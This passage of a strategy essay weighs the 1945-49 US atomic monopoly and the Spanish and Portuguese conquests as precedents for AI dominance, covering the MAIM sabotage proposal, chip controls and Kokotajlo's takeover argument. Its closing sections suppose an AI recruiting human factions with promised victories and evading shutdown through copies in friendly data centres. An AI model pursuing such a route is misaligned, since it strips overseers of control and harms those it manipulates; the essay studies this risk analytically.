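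Very few Americans knew any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts that Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that hardly anyone could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Military planners did not know either, and a plan from July 1947 assumed that 100 to 200 bombs would be available, around ten times the real number. President Truman was shocked when he learned how small the stockpile was.

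Writers who imagine a state with a decisive lead in AI usually assume that its leaders know what they have, but in 1947 secrecy kept the people writing American war plans from knowing what the United States had.

### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The United States did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, force it out of Eastern Europe or stop it from building a bomb. There are three main explanations.

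**The United States had too few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them.** The figures above support this up to 1948. It is less convincing for 1949, although the Dayton exercise suggests the crews were still not ready.

**The Soviet army could have taken Western Europe despite the American monopoly.** American planners thought the Soviet Union could mobilize as many as 245 divisions and overrun most of Europe in 45 days. The United States had cut its army from over 8 million people in 1945 to under 1 million by mid-1947, and had only one division left in Europe. The planners expected troops to retreat as far as the Pyrenees while bombers attacked Soviet industry.

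It was not clear that atomic bombing would win a war against the Soviet Union. In 1947, planners thought that dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities might make the Soviet government ask for peace. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, warned them that destroying a country's industry would not decide a war. Planners later forecast that an attack with up to 292 bombs would kill 2.7 million people, but the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million in the war against Germany and still won.

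**American leaders and the public were unwilling to start such a war.** Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. But in May 1948, after officers briefed Truman on a war plan that relied on atomic bombs, he asked for an alternative without them. He said the bombs might be banned before a war began, and the American people might not allow their use "for aggressive purposes". His Secretary of Defense told the military to ignore the request.

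#### The Berlin blockade

The best test of these explanations began a month later, in June 1948, when Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. The city had about two million people and lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States had around 50 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

If the monopoly had amounted to domination, Stalin would hardly have dared to blockade Berlin, or Truman could have ended the blockade with an ultimatum. Instead, American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Truman did send B-29s to Britain in July 1948, and newspapers treated them as an atomic threat, but they were ordinary B-29s that could not carry atomic bombs.

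The shortage of usable weapons explains this bluff well. Because the Soviet army was strong, Truman didn't accept a proposal from his commander in Germany to send an armed convoy to Berlin by road. If the convoy had started a war, the United States might have saved West Berlin's two million people but lost France.

The evidence for restraint is more mixed. During the crisis Truman refused to hand the bombs over to the military, telling his advisers that these were not ordinary weapons because they killed women and children. But in September the National Security Council adopted a policy that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic bombs, with the decision left to the president, and Truman privately said he would use them if he had to. He was reluctant to use the bombs, but the crisis seems to have made him less so.

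The Berlin blockade is not enough to fully distinguish among the three explanations, because all of them predict that the United States would be cautious. It is also unclear how much the bomb restrained Stalin. Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, and fear of an atomic war may have been one reason.

The years after the monopoly give a better test of the shortage explanation. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs, far more than the Soviet Union, and still did not attack. A lack of bombs can't explain that. Fear for Europe, the danger from the few Soviet bombs, and unwillingness to kill millions of people in a war of choice must have mattered more. The shortage probably explains why American threats were weak in 1948, and the other causes explain why the United States did not start a preventive war later, when it was much stronger.

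This makes 1945 a poor example of a decisive strategic advantage. For most of the monopoly, the United States probably could not have dominated the Soviet Union even if it had tried. It could have destroyed several Soviet cities, but that is a much weaker kind of power.

### What the full history predicts

A forecaster who used only this case would expect a sharp technical threshold, because a nuclear chain reaction either happens or it doesn't. But the bomb's effect on military power was more gradual. The total explosive power of the American stockpile grew almost 700-fold between 1949 and 1955, largely because of the hydrogen bomb, and most of the increase came after the Soviet Union had built its own bomb.

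The forecaster would also expect the lead to last about four years, and the leader to overestimate how long it will last. Before the Soviet test in 1949, American war planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb that year. A group of Manhattan Project physicists had been more realistic, warning the government in June 1945 that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long and that an arms race would follow.

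By common estimates, spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building the bomb, which is less than people often suppose. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. Even with this help, the Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash program in August 1945, while the Manhattan Project had taken three.

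The American budget suggests why stolen drawings gave the Soviet Union only limited help. Design was a small part of the bomb's cost, and the drawings could not supply uranium mines, reactors or plants. They did spare Soviet scientists some dead ends, and Hiroshima had already shown that a bomb would work.

The result was mutual deterrence instead of conquest, though this took time to develop. In 1949 the Soviet Union had carried out one successful test and had few means of reaching American cities. Norris (2013) notes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, only the United States had mature nuclear forces. American governments kept seeking a technical edge through hydrogen bombs, smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. Norris finds that the Soviet Union eventually matched each advance, and that the United States could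 never use its superiority while it lasted.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues base their main proposal on this history. As they tell it, the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dared attack because the other could destroy it in return. They expect AI to produce something similar, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that seeks dominance through superintelligence must expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished.

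The argument is that states have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because they may be at the rival's mercy if it controls the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. They could begin with spying, then tamper with the software or secretly sabotage the training process. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, they could bomb the data center or threaten other targets.

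The paper argues that defending against all this would be very hard. No current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes relations between the major AI powers, but that governments should make it more stable. Governments could agree on which acts count as escalation, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals inspect sites so nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

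Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone.

A closer precedent is preventive attack on another country's nuclear program, but the early record gives the theory little support. The United States did not attack the Soviet program in the 1940s. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that it seriously considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s, but it did not attack then either, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and used them to copy the bomb rather than sabotage the project, although the two countries were allies at the time.

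Later cases fit better. Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, damaged Iran's nuclear program, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

#### Horowitz's reply

Horowitz thinks China is unlikely to attack the United States to stop it from reaching AGI, partly because he doubts that AGI is a finish line and that coming second would be worthless. In the ChinaTalk interview he gave a third reason, that an attacker would need to know how close its rival was, what to hit and when.

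The nuclear comparison most strongly supports Horowitz's point about the need to see the finish line. In 1949, aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test. According to the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials still refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. A superintelligent system would leave no such physical trace, and its own developers might disagree about whether they had built one.

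Horowitz also doubts that an attack would achieve much. There are many data centers, so destroying one would not stop a country's AI work. If one site did become decisive, its owners would have strong reasons to protect it. He regards AI as "a general purpose technology, not a specific widget", which implies there may be no single target like the plants at Hanford. A surprise attack in peacetime on a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons would also have almost no precedent.

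These arguments are strong against an open military strike but weaker against covert sabotage, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues mainly have in mind. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software. A moderately worried state might spoil a training run even though it would never fire a missile. AI training often goes wrong by itself, so the victim might not notice the sabotage.

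Horowitz accepts that China could become much more unpleasant as AI advances, and he assumes that AI companies already face constant hacking attempts. But he doubts that such methods would be decisive, and he complains that claims about them are hard to test because nobody specifies what evidence would count against them.

Sabotage that nobody notices also can't deter anyone, because deterrence requires the leader to know that rivals are able and willing to interfere. Sabotage that is easier to hide may be better at delaying a project, but it works less well as a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues partly recognize this when they say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. But a state that reveals how it would break into a rival's data center also helps the rival keep it out.

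### How far AI resembles the bomb

In the 1940s the main use of nuclear fission was a bomb for destroying cities. Fission later powered submarines and electricity grids, but it couldn't help an army sort intelligence, repair trucks or plan supplies, as AI can. A lead in AI might therefore be useful in many situations where nobody would consider dropping an atomic bomb, so the American monopoly may understate what an AI leader could do. Truman had little to threaten Stalin with except mass killing, while a state with superior AI might disable an air defense network or win a small war without killing many people.

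The same breadth makes AI harder to contain. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that a fairly clear line separates peaceful from military nuclear work. A power station doesn't need uranium as highly enriched as a bomb does, so inspectors can look for the extra enrichment. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find medicines could also help someone make a nerve agent.

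AI is also much easier to copy. Moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges to another country takes a large operation that intelligence agencies are likely to notice, but a finished AI model is a set of files. If its developer publishes the files, nobody can recall them, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove the safeguards.

Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still had to build the plants and make the plutonium. A spy who steals an AI model gets the finished product, so it seems optimistic to expect secrecy alone to preserve a four-year lead in AI.

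Companies have also replaced the state as the main builders. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models produced by firms in 2023 and two by governments. Truman could decide who had custody of every American bomb, but a president today would first have to take control of AI from companies that own it and sell it abroad.

Another problem is that an AI may not do what its owner wants. The Modern War Institute points out that nuclear security means controlling people, through orders, locks and treaties, whereas the owner of a superintelligent system would also have to control the system itself.

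Klyman and Piliero add that AI's advantages don't level off. Once a country can destroy all of its enemy's cities, more bombs add little, which helped the weaker side deter the stronger one. If better AI always beats slightly worse AI, having the second-best AI may protect a country much less than having the second-largest arsenal did in the Cold War. But an AI leader would still have to overcome its rivals' nuclear missiles before it could treat those rivals the way Truman might have hoped to treat Stalin in 1945, when the Soviet Union had no bomb.

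#### Chips as the new uranium

Defenders of the nuclear comparison have a good answer to the point about copying, which is that the scarce material in AI is compute, the specialized chips that train and run the models. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, by licensing their sale, tracking each one and inspecting the buildings that hold them. The United States has partly acted on this idea through export controls, which it tightened again in 2026.

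The comparison has considerable merit. Chips are physical objects, and very few factories can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. Klyman and Piliero, who are skeptical of the nuclear analogy overall, accept this part of it and estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

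Chips may be easier to control than uranium in one way. A chip could work out roughly where it is by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places, then shut itself down if someone had moved it to the wrong country.

Compute also limits what a thief can do with a stolen model, as it does for China in the *AI 2027* story. Although a model's files are easy to copy, a thief without enough chips is somewhat like the Soviet Union in 1945, which had a stolen bomb design but no plants to produce the fissile material. But a thief who wants to run only one copy, perhaps to look for weaknesses in a power grid's software, needs far fewer chips.

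The comparison also gets weaker over time. Bomb designers learned to use fissile material more efficiently, but every bomb still needed some. The computing power needed for a given level of AI falls much faster. At the rate Aschenbrenner uses, with algorithms becoming about three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years, which is as long as the American monopoly lasted. Chip controls could therefore keep a rival behind the leader for years, but somewhat later the rival could still reach the level of AI that first caused alarm.

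## Case history: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In the early sixteenth century, two small Spanish forces brought down the largest empires in the Americas, and a Portuguese commander with about a thousand soldiers seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and two years later governed the ruins of an empire of several million people, whereas Truman, with an atomic monopoly and the world's strongest economy, could not dominate the Soviet Union. The conquests are natural examples for anyone who thinks a small actor could take over a large part of the world.

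### Kokotajlo's argument

In an essay published by AI Impacts in February 2020, Kokotajlo disputes the assumption that an AI would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He had heard it from Katja Grace, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others, in an argument that a takeover by one AI is unlikely. According to that argument, an AI in a laboratory, unlike China or the United States, does not start out powerful, and no single system will outgrow all the others if progress in AI is spread across many laboratories.

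Kokotajlo replies that the conquistadors had a tiny fraction of the resources of the peoples they conquered. They also knew very little about the places they invaded and spent much of their time fighting each other. He concludes that a small AI taking over the world in "mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think.

Kokotajlo gives technology part of the credit and strategic and diplomatic skill the rest. To argue that technology was not enough, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He attributes the conquistadors' skill to experience rather than genius, because it would be odd for one corner of Europe to produce so many great commanders at once. The Spanish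 had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. Their opponents had never dealt with such people before.

The thought experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 500 warriors might have failed however cunning they were. They would have belonged to a local people with old enemies, and no ships would have brought them more horses and gunpowder.

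In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror presents himself as the ruler everyone expects everyone else to accept, and defeats his rivals one at a time. Each victory brings him allies for the next battle, who may include the beaten rival. If conquest works this way, it doesn't matter much whether the conqueror is stronger than everybody combined, because he never has to fight them all at once.

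Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might follow this route with only better software, for example to fly military drones, aim missile defenses, break into networks and write propaganda.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Cortés landed in April 1519 with around 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He had left Cuba without the governor's permission, which made him legally a traitor, and he needed a success large enough to earn a royal pardon. In July he sank his ships so that his men could not turn back, then marched toward Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs' island capital of more than 200,000 people.

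Cortés came close to defeat in September, when he entered Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that the Aztecs had never absorbed. In *Xicotencatl*, Hassig describes how the Tlaxcalans lured the Spaniards into ambushes and then attacked at night, when guns and crossbows were hard to aim. They killed more than 45 Spaniards. Cortés was down to about 250 men, not all of them fit to fight, and about ten horses, all wounded. Hassig thinks he was bound to lose if the fighting went on, but the rulers of Tlaxcala ordered their general to stop and offered the Spaniards an alliance.

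Cortés reached Tenochtitlan in November and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. The following spring the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force to arrest Cortés, who marched to the coast, defeated it and took its soldiers into his own army. While he was away, the men he had left in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards fled along the causeways on the night of June 30, 1520. Townsend (2003) estimates in *Burying the White Gods* that 400 to 600 of them died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans.

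Tlaxcala took the survivors in, and more Spanish ships kept arriving, seven in mid-1520 and three early the next year. At a muster in April 1521, Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 men with crossbows or guns, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 cannons. Despite two years of heavy losses, he had nearly twice as many Spaniards as he had landed with. Tlaxcalan workers cut the timber for 13 small warships, which he used to control the lake around the capital.

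Kokotajlo puts Cortés's force at the final siege of Tenochtitlan at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. By those numbers, Spaniards made up about one percent of that force or less. The city fell in August 1521 after nearly three months. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

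All these figures are uncertain. Estimates of the Aztec army's size differ almost fourfold. Hassig counts more than 865 Spanish dead by the time the survivors of the flight reached Tlaxcala, well above Townsend's figure for the causeways. Cortés's letters to the king of Spain are the only eyewitness account that certainly dates from the conquest. Other conquistadors wrote theirs much later, some of them forty or sixty years after the events, and no Indigenous account survives from the 1520s or 1530s.

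Cortés also had a legal reason to distort events. The king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so it helped Cortés to report that Moctezuma had submitted early and that his people had then rebelled. In the letters, Cortés arrests Moctezuma a week after arriving and rules through him for more than five months. Townsend, building on work by the historian Francis Brooks, thinks Cortés was an honored guest until about April 1520 and seized the emperor only when the rival Spanish force appeared. This matters for using the case as a precedent, because the popular version has a few hundred men controlling an empire for half a year by holding its ruler. In Townsend's account they held him for about eighty days, and the city was in revolt by the end of that time.

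### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic had swept through it and the emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro promised that he came in peace. Atahualpa brought unarmed attendants to a meeting, where the Spaniards killed the attendants and captured him. For months the Incas obeyed the orders he gave in captivity. Pizarro then killed him, joined forces with some Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco.

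Spanish control was not complete until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The Spaniards' puppet emperor, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, though he failed to retake Cuzco. The conquistadors then fought a civil war among themselves. The sources for Peru are even poorer than those for Mexico. The archaeologist R. Alan Covey warns that few people at the time recorded the last days of Inca rule, and that Spaniards who took no part in the conquest wrote most of the printed accounts (cited in Dyck, 2024, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*).

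In 1506, eight years after the first Europeans sailed around Africa into the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled the ocean's trade. According to Kokotajlo, he had done so by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He found local allies, as Cortés and Pizarro did, but he had more support from home. His enemies knew about gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. The Portuguese had somewhat better ships, armor and guns, but no epidemic or civil war helped them.

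Albuquerque wanted ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought it undervalued Portuguese seamanship. The monsoon winds reverse direction twice a year, so merchants followed a predictable yearly circuit, which must have made their trade easier for a strong fleet to control.

### The dispute over disease

The main objection to Kokotajlo's explanation came from Matthew Barnett, one of the essay's readers. From his reading of historians and popular writers, including Jared Diamond, Barnett understood them to agree that European diseases had defeated the Aztecs and Incas, with technology and strategy playing a small part. By some estimates, these diseases eventually killed 90 to 95 percent of the native population of the Americas. Barnett pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although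 many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried. If disease was the main cause, he argued, the case is a warning about AI-designed pandemics and has little to do with AI strategy.

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He also argued that his conclusion would hold even if disease had cut the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90 percent. He had claimed that a force with a small advantage could take over a region 10,000 times its size. With that reduction, the figure would be 1,000 times, which is nearly as surprising.

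Barnett argued that a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses more than 90 percent of its power. Its commanders are dead, many survivors are sick or blind, nobody tends the crops, and the society may no longer be able to act together. He thought it trivial to say that a small, organized group can take over a civilization in that condition. This is the central disagreement, because Kokotajlo's arithmetic works only if power falls roughly in proportion to population.

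In Mexico, the timing of the smallpox epidemic supports Kokotajlo. Hassig finds that smallpox arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés in 1520 and was raging in Tenochtitlan by the autumn. By then Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, entered the capital, seized the emperor and been driven out, so disease cannot explain those events. Smallpox also struck both sides. It killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitlahuac, but also Maxixcatl, the Tlaxcalan king who most favored the Spaniards, leaving a boy of twelve or thirteen in his place. The epidemic may well have made the final siege easier, but Cortés still had to fight his way into the city.

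Barnett's case is stronger for Peru. Smallpox spread overland from Spanish settlements in Panama and Colombia and reached the Incas before Pizarro did. In about 1526 it killed the emperor Huayna Capac and then his heir, and the war of succession that followed gave Pizarro his opportunity. Kokotajlo answered that civil wars are common enough without epidemics. That is true, but the lesson then applies only to an empire already in civil war. Kokotajlo conceded this for a time by adding "in times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion.

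Disease probably mattered most after the famous battles. As the native population shrank over the following decades, expelling the Spanish became much harder.

### Kokotajlo's scored predictions

Kokotajlo had based the essay on Wikipedia articles. He then began reading a 1,400-page edition of the histories of Mexico and Peru by William Prescott, a nineteenth-century American historian, and posted predictions about what he would find, most of them with probabilities. After finishing the book, he scored the predictions himself.

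| Prediction | Probability | Kokotajlo's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed comparable numbers of Cortés's allies and enemies (within a factor of ten) | 80% | Yes, though the book gives no totals |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes, and possibly more than 50% |
| The book will show disease helping the Spanish to keep control later | 60% | Between unclear and no |
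| Cortés knew much more than Aztec leaders about earlier contacts with Europeans | 90% | Probably, but the gap was smaller than expected |
| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spanish understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Armor was the most important technology, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
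| In Peru, disease mattered mainly by reducing numbers and starting a civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro designed his strategy to learn from Cortés | 90% | Yes, he even interviewed him |
| The Incas knew at most vaguely what had happened to the Aztecs | 90% | Yes, they knew nothing |

His theory credited the conquistadors with superior cunning, but after reading 1,400 pages he could not say whether the Aztecs had been less cunning. They had made mistakes, such as not ambushing Cortés on the causeways, but he could not tell how unreasonable those decisions had been at the time. Aztec intelligence was also better than he had expected. The evidence for his theory is strongest on the gap in experience, above all in Peru, where Pizarro had studied the fall of the Aztecs and his opponents had never heard of it.

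Publishing the predictions in advance was a good guard against hindsight, but the predictions were a weak test of the history. One commenter complained that the scoring conditions were vague. Kokotajlo also judged his own forecasts, and several of them were about what he would conclude. For example, the prediction that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance without disease mostly tests whether he would change his mind.

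The choice of book is a bigger problem. Another commenter warned that Prescott lacked many documents that historians have used since, and suggested more recent works. Dyck's review essay on eight newer books treats Prescott as the head of a tradition in which brave, resourceful and technologically advanced Europeans do all the important things and Indigenous people have secondary roles. His book is therefore a weak test of whether the conquistadors won through skill and technology, because he already favored that explanation. Kokotajlo later said he had read three long histories in all. He withdrew his caveat about chaos and stood by the original essay.

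### Allies with plans of their own

Recent historians reject the premise that a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires. Dyck writes that scholars have spent most of five centuries asking how this happened, and that the question is misleading. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, one of the books Dyck reviews, Matthew Restall counts the story of a handful of great adventurers among the myths. A significant number of the conquistadors were Black Africans, and many more were Indigenous. Carballo, in *Native conquistadors*, calls it a "blatant falsehood" that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire, and argues that the invasion would have been impossible without native allies. Tlaxcala alone supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat to. Hassig concludes, in *Mexico and the Spanish conquest*, that the conquest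 was less a Spanish victory than a victory of Indians over other Indians, which the Spaniards were able to exploit.

Kokotajlo openly acknowledged Cortés's allies, and in the discussion after his talk he said they made up 98 percent of the army. The historians' main challenge to him is over whether Cortés was directing his allies or they were directing him.

Hassig's account of Tlaxcala is the best evidence on this. Two of Tlaxcala's four provinces competed for leadership. Maxixcatl ruled the one with the main market, and the family of the general Xicotencatl ruled the one that controlled the army. A victory over the Spaniards would have made Xicotencatl stronger, so Maxixcatl had good reason to argue for peace. When the rulers ordered a halt, Xicotencatl refused four times and gave in only after Maxixcatl's troops and those of an allied city left the field.

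The Tlaxcalans also had a military reason to change sides. They were slowly losing their long struggle with the Aztecs. Armies in central Mexico tried to break through the enemy's line and attack it from the flanks, which was extremely difficult when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish cannons, crossbows and horsemen could break a line, but the few hundred Spaniards needed a large Tlaxcalan army to exploit the gap.

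Hassig even suspects that the Tlaxcalans chose the next target, Cholula. Cortés detoured there on his way to Tenochtitlan and massacred the city's leaders, claiming to have discovered a plot. Cholula had been Tlaxcala's ally until it switched to the Aztec side a year or two earlier, and Maxixcatl's family had ties there. The massacre brought the city back to Tlaxcala's side and left the Spaniards with no way to befriend the Aztecs. If Hassig is right, some of the diplomatic cunning that Kokotajlo credits to Cortés was Maxixcatl's.

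The Tlaxcalans misjudged what would happen after they won. Carballo explains that a victorious city in Mesoamerica usually demanded taxes and left local rulers, religion and trade alone. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the direct rule Spain was starting to impose. Even so, they negotiated partial self-government for the rest of the century, which suggests they were less naive than in the popular story.

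### How large the gap in weapons was

Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies, but argues that technology kept the allies loyal. Cortés burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala asked for peace. During the siege, the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many of Cortés's allies went home. By his account, they came back after messengers reported that another ship had landed with gunpowder and crossbows. People in the region could see that nobody in Mexico could cut off the Spanish supply of men and weapons.

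Townsend also thinks the gap was very large. An Aztec archer could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but metal armor stopped most arrows, and three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. In the campaign that followed the flight from Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards fought for several weeks and through many battles before one of them died of wounds. Townsend considers it inevitable that Cortés or some later expedition would defeat the Aztecs. She follows Diamond in tracing the gap to wild plants. Eurasia had protein-rich crops such as wheat and peas, while the Americas had nothing as good until farmers had spent thousands of years improving maize. Eurasians therefore settled down to farm much earlier and had longer to develop metalworking and everything that followed from it. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay quoted a military historian who put Native American military technology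 "thousands of years behind" that of the Old World's farming societies.

Kokotajlo considers this exaggerated. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. The Aztecs came close to wiping them out more than once.

Both descriptions may be accurate. Two hundred armored men could beat a much larger force in an open field and still be helpless inside a hostile city of 200,000. But the disagreement matters for Kokotajlo's argument, because if Townsend is right, Mexico shows what a small force can do with a very large technological advantage, willing allies and a steady flow of ships. Albuquerque would then be the best remaining example of conquest with slightly better technology, though he captured ports rather than an empire.

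The losing side also learned quickly. The Aztecs made extra-long spears against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners couldn't aim at them, and lured two Spanish ships into shallow water. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had no powder for it. In Peru, the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Spanish lead was already shrinking in these respects, but Tenochtitlan fell little more than a year after serious fighting with the Aztecs began.

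### Europeans in Asia and Africa

If a modest advantage in technology and experience were usually enough, Europeans should have conquered large parts of Asia and Africa soon after Albuquerque. *Empires of the Weak*, a 2019 book by the political scientist Jason Sharman, argues that they did not. According to a summary in Asian Review of Books, until well into the eighteenth century Europeans outside the Americas held at best some coastal ports, often because a local ruler let them. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed many men and much money to North Africa and gained little. In 1698 the Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese despite its European-style fortifications. Sharman thinks people have combined a few famous victories, from Cortés and Vasco da Gama to the British in India, into a false story of four centuries of Western dominance.

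These failures also count against Kokotajlo's claim that he did not pick his cases to suit his argument. He wrote that the conquistadors did not make many failed attempts for each success, and that there was no second Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to fail to conquer. But the same small country, Portugal, also fought in North Africa in this period and lost.

Sharman probably goes too far in the other direction. European ships had a real advantage at sea, and by the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any other power in India. Its rise began in 1757 at the Battle of Plassey, when its commander, Robert Clive, persuaded the chief general of the ruler of Bengal to change sides with much of his army. The company had told Clive to set up a modest trading post and stay out of local politics. Plassey looks a lot like Mexico, with a small foreign force, a discontented local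 faction and a huge prize. But it came almost 250 years after Albuquerque's campaigns, and Europeans had been on the coasts of India with good ships and guns all that time. The opportunity must therefore have depended on something rarer than technology.

Sharman also stresses that even in the Americas, Europeans took decades or centuries to turn early victories into control. Kokotajlo has a good answer. He thinks the important date is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, which may come long before the invaders control daily life. By that standard the Aztecs had lost by 1521, even though Spanish officials ruled through local nobles for years afterward. The Inca case is less clear, because Manco Inca's rebellion came fairly close to succeeding.

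### What the corrected history predicts

An outsider can overthrow a much stronger power by leading a coalition of people who already want that power gone, provided the outsider's opponents don't yet know how it fights or what it wants. The outsider's strength matters mainly because it makes the coalition worth joining. A forecaster who used only these cases would expect the decisive moves to be political, and would expect the allies to think they were using the outsider and find out too late that they were wrong.

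Discontent is as common now as it was in 1519. Every great power has rivals abroad and opponents at home, and some of them would accept help from almost anyone.

Ignorance of distant conquests is much less common today. The Incas had still heard nothing about the fall of Tenochtitlan eleven years later, while a modern government would learn of such an event within hours and could copy the new methods or prepare for them. Kokotajlo himself cites Japan in the 1850s, which was probably at least as far behind the Western powers in technology as the Aztecs had been behind Spain. Japan modernized its economy and army and kept its independence, and he suggests that this was because its leaders were not at the same disadvantage in strategy and diplomacy.

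Watching a rival doesn't always reveal what it can do, though. Moctezuma had people watching the coast from 1517, and his painters recorded how many men, horses and ships Cortés brought. Messengers reported on every stage of the march, according to Townsend. Moctezuma's advisers searched their records for an explanation of the strangers and found almost nothing useful. A government today might likewise know how many chips a rival has and how its AI scores on every test, and still not know what the AI could do in a war.

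The Aztecs also had no way to strike Spain, whereas a modern state facing conquest might have nuclear weapons to fire at the conqueror's cities. This is probably the largest difference between the cases, and it makes open conquest of a nuclear power far more dangerous than anything Cortés attempted. Nuclear weapons offer less protection against a conqueror who works through allies inside the country. If one faction of a nuclear state seized power with an outsider's help, it would control the missiles, and the losing faction might have no target for them anyway.

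A reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked why companies and strong states don't take over weak countries more often today if small forces can conquer large territories. The reader suggested that a leading power might punish the attempt, that leaders dislike the risk, and that there may be little money in it. A leading power with advanced AI would have less to fear from punishment, but the risk and the lack of profit might still deter it.

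### A state or an AI as the conquistador

The conquests are a poor analogy for a state with powerful AI, although Hendrycks and colleagues use them as one. The conquistadors were mysterious newcomers, whereas such a state's neighbors would have dealt with it for generations and would have alliances and war plans ready. Some discontented countries might still join it, but others would see the danger to themselves much sooner than the Tlaxcalans did.

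An AI acting for itself is a closer match to the conquistadors, because nobody would have dealt with anything like it before. It would need people's help, so it would have to offer them something, such as victory in an election, a war or a commercial rivalry. Each group that accepted could reasonably believe itself to be in charge. Allying with Cortés was sensible for Maxixcatl, a Tlaxcalan king with a dangerous enemy abroad and a rival at home. A government or company that relied on AI to beat a competitor might be making the same kind of decision.

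The match is still imperfect. The Spaniards in Tenochtitlan depended on their hosts for food, and when the Aztecs stopped supplying it, the horses ate the straw floor mats. But the Spaniards could fight their way out, retreat to their allies in Tlaxcala and wait for ships. An AI depends on its hosts for electricity and chips, and if they cut the power, it can't keep running unless copies of it are already running somewhere else. Data centers in a friendly country might give those copies a refuge, as Tlaxcala did for the Spaniards.

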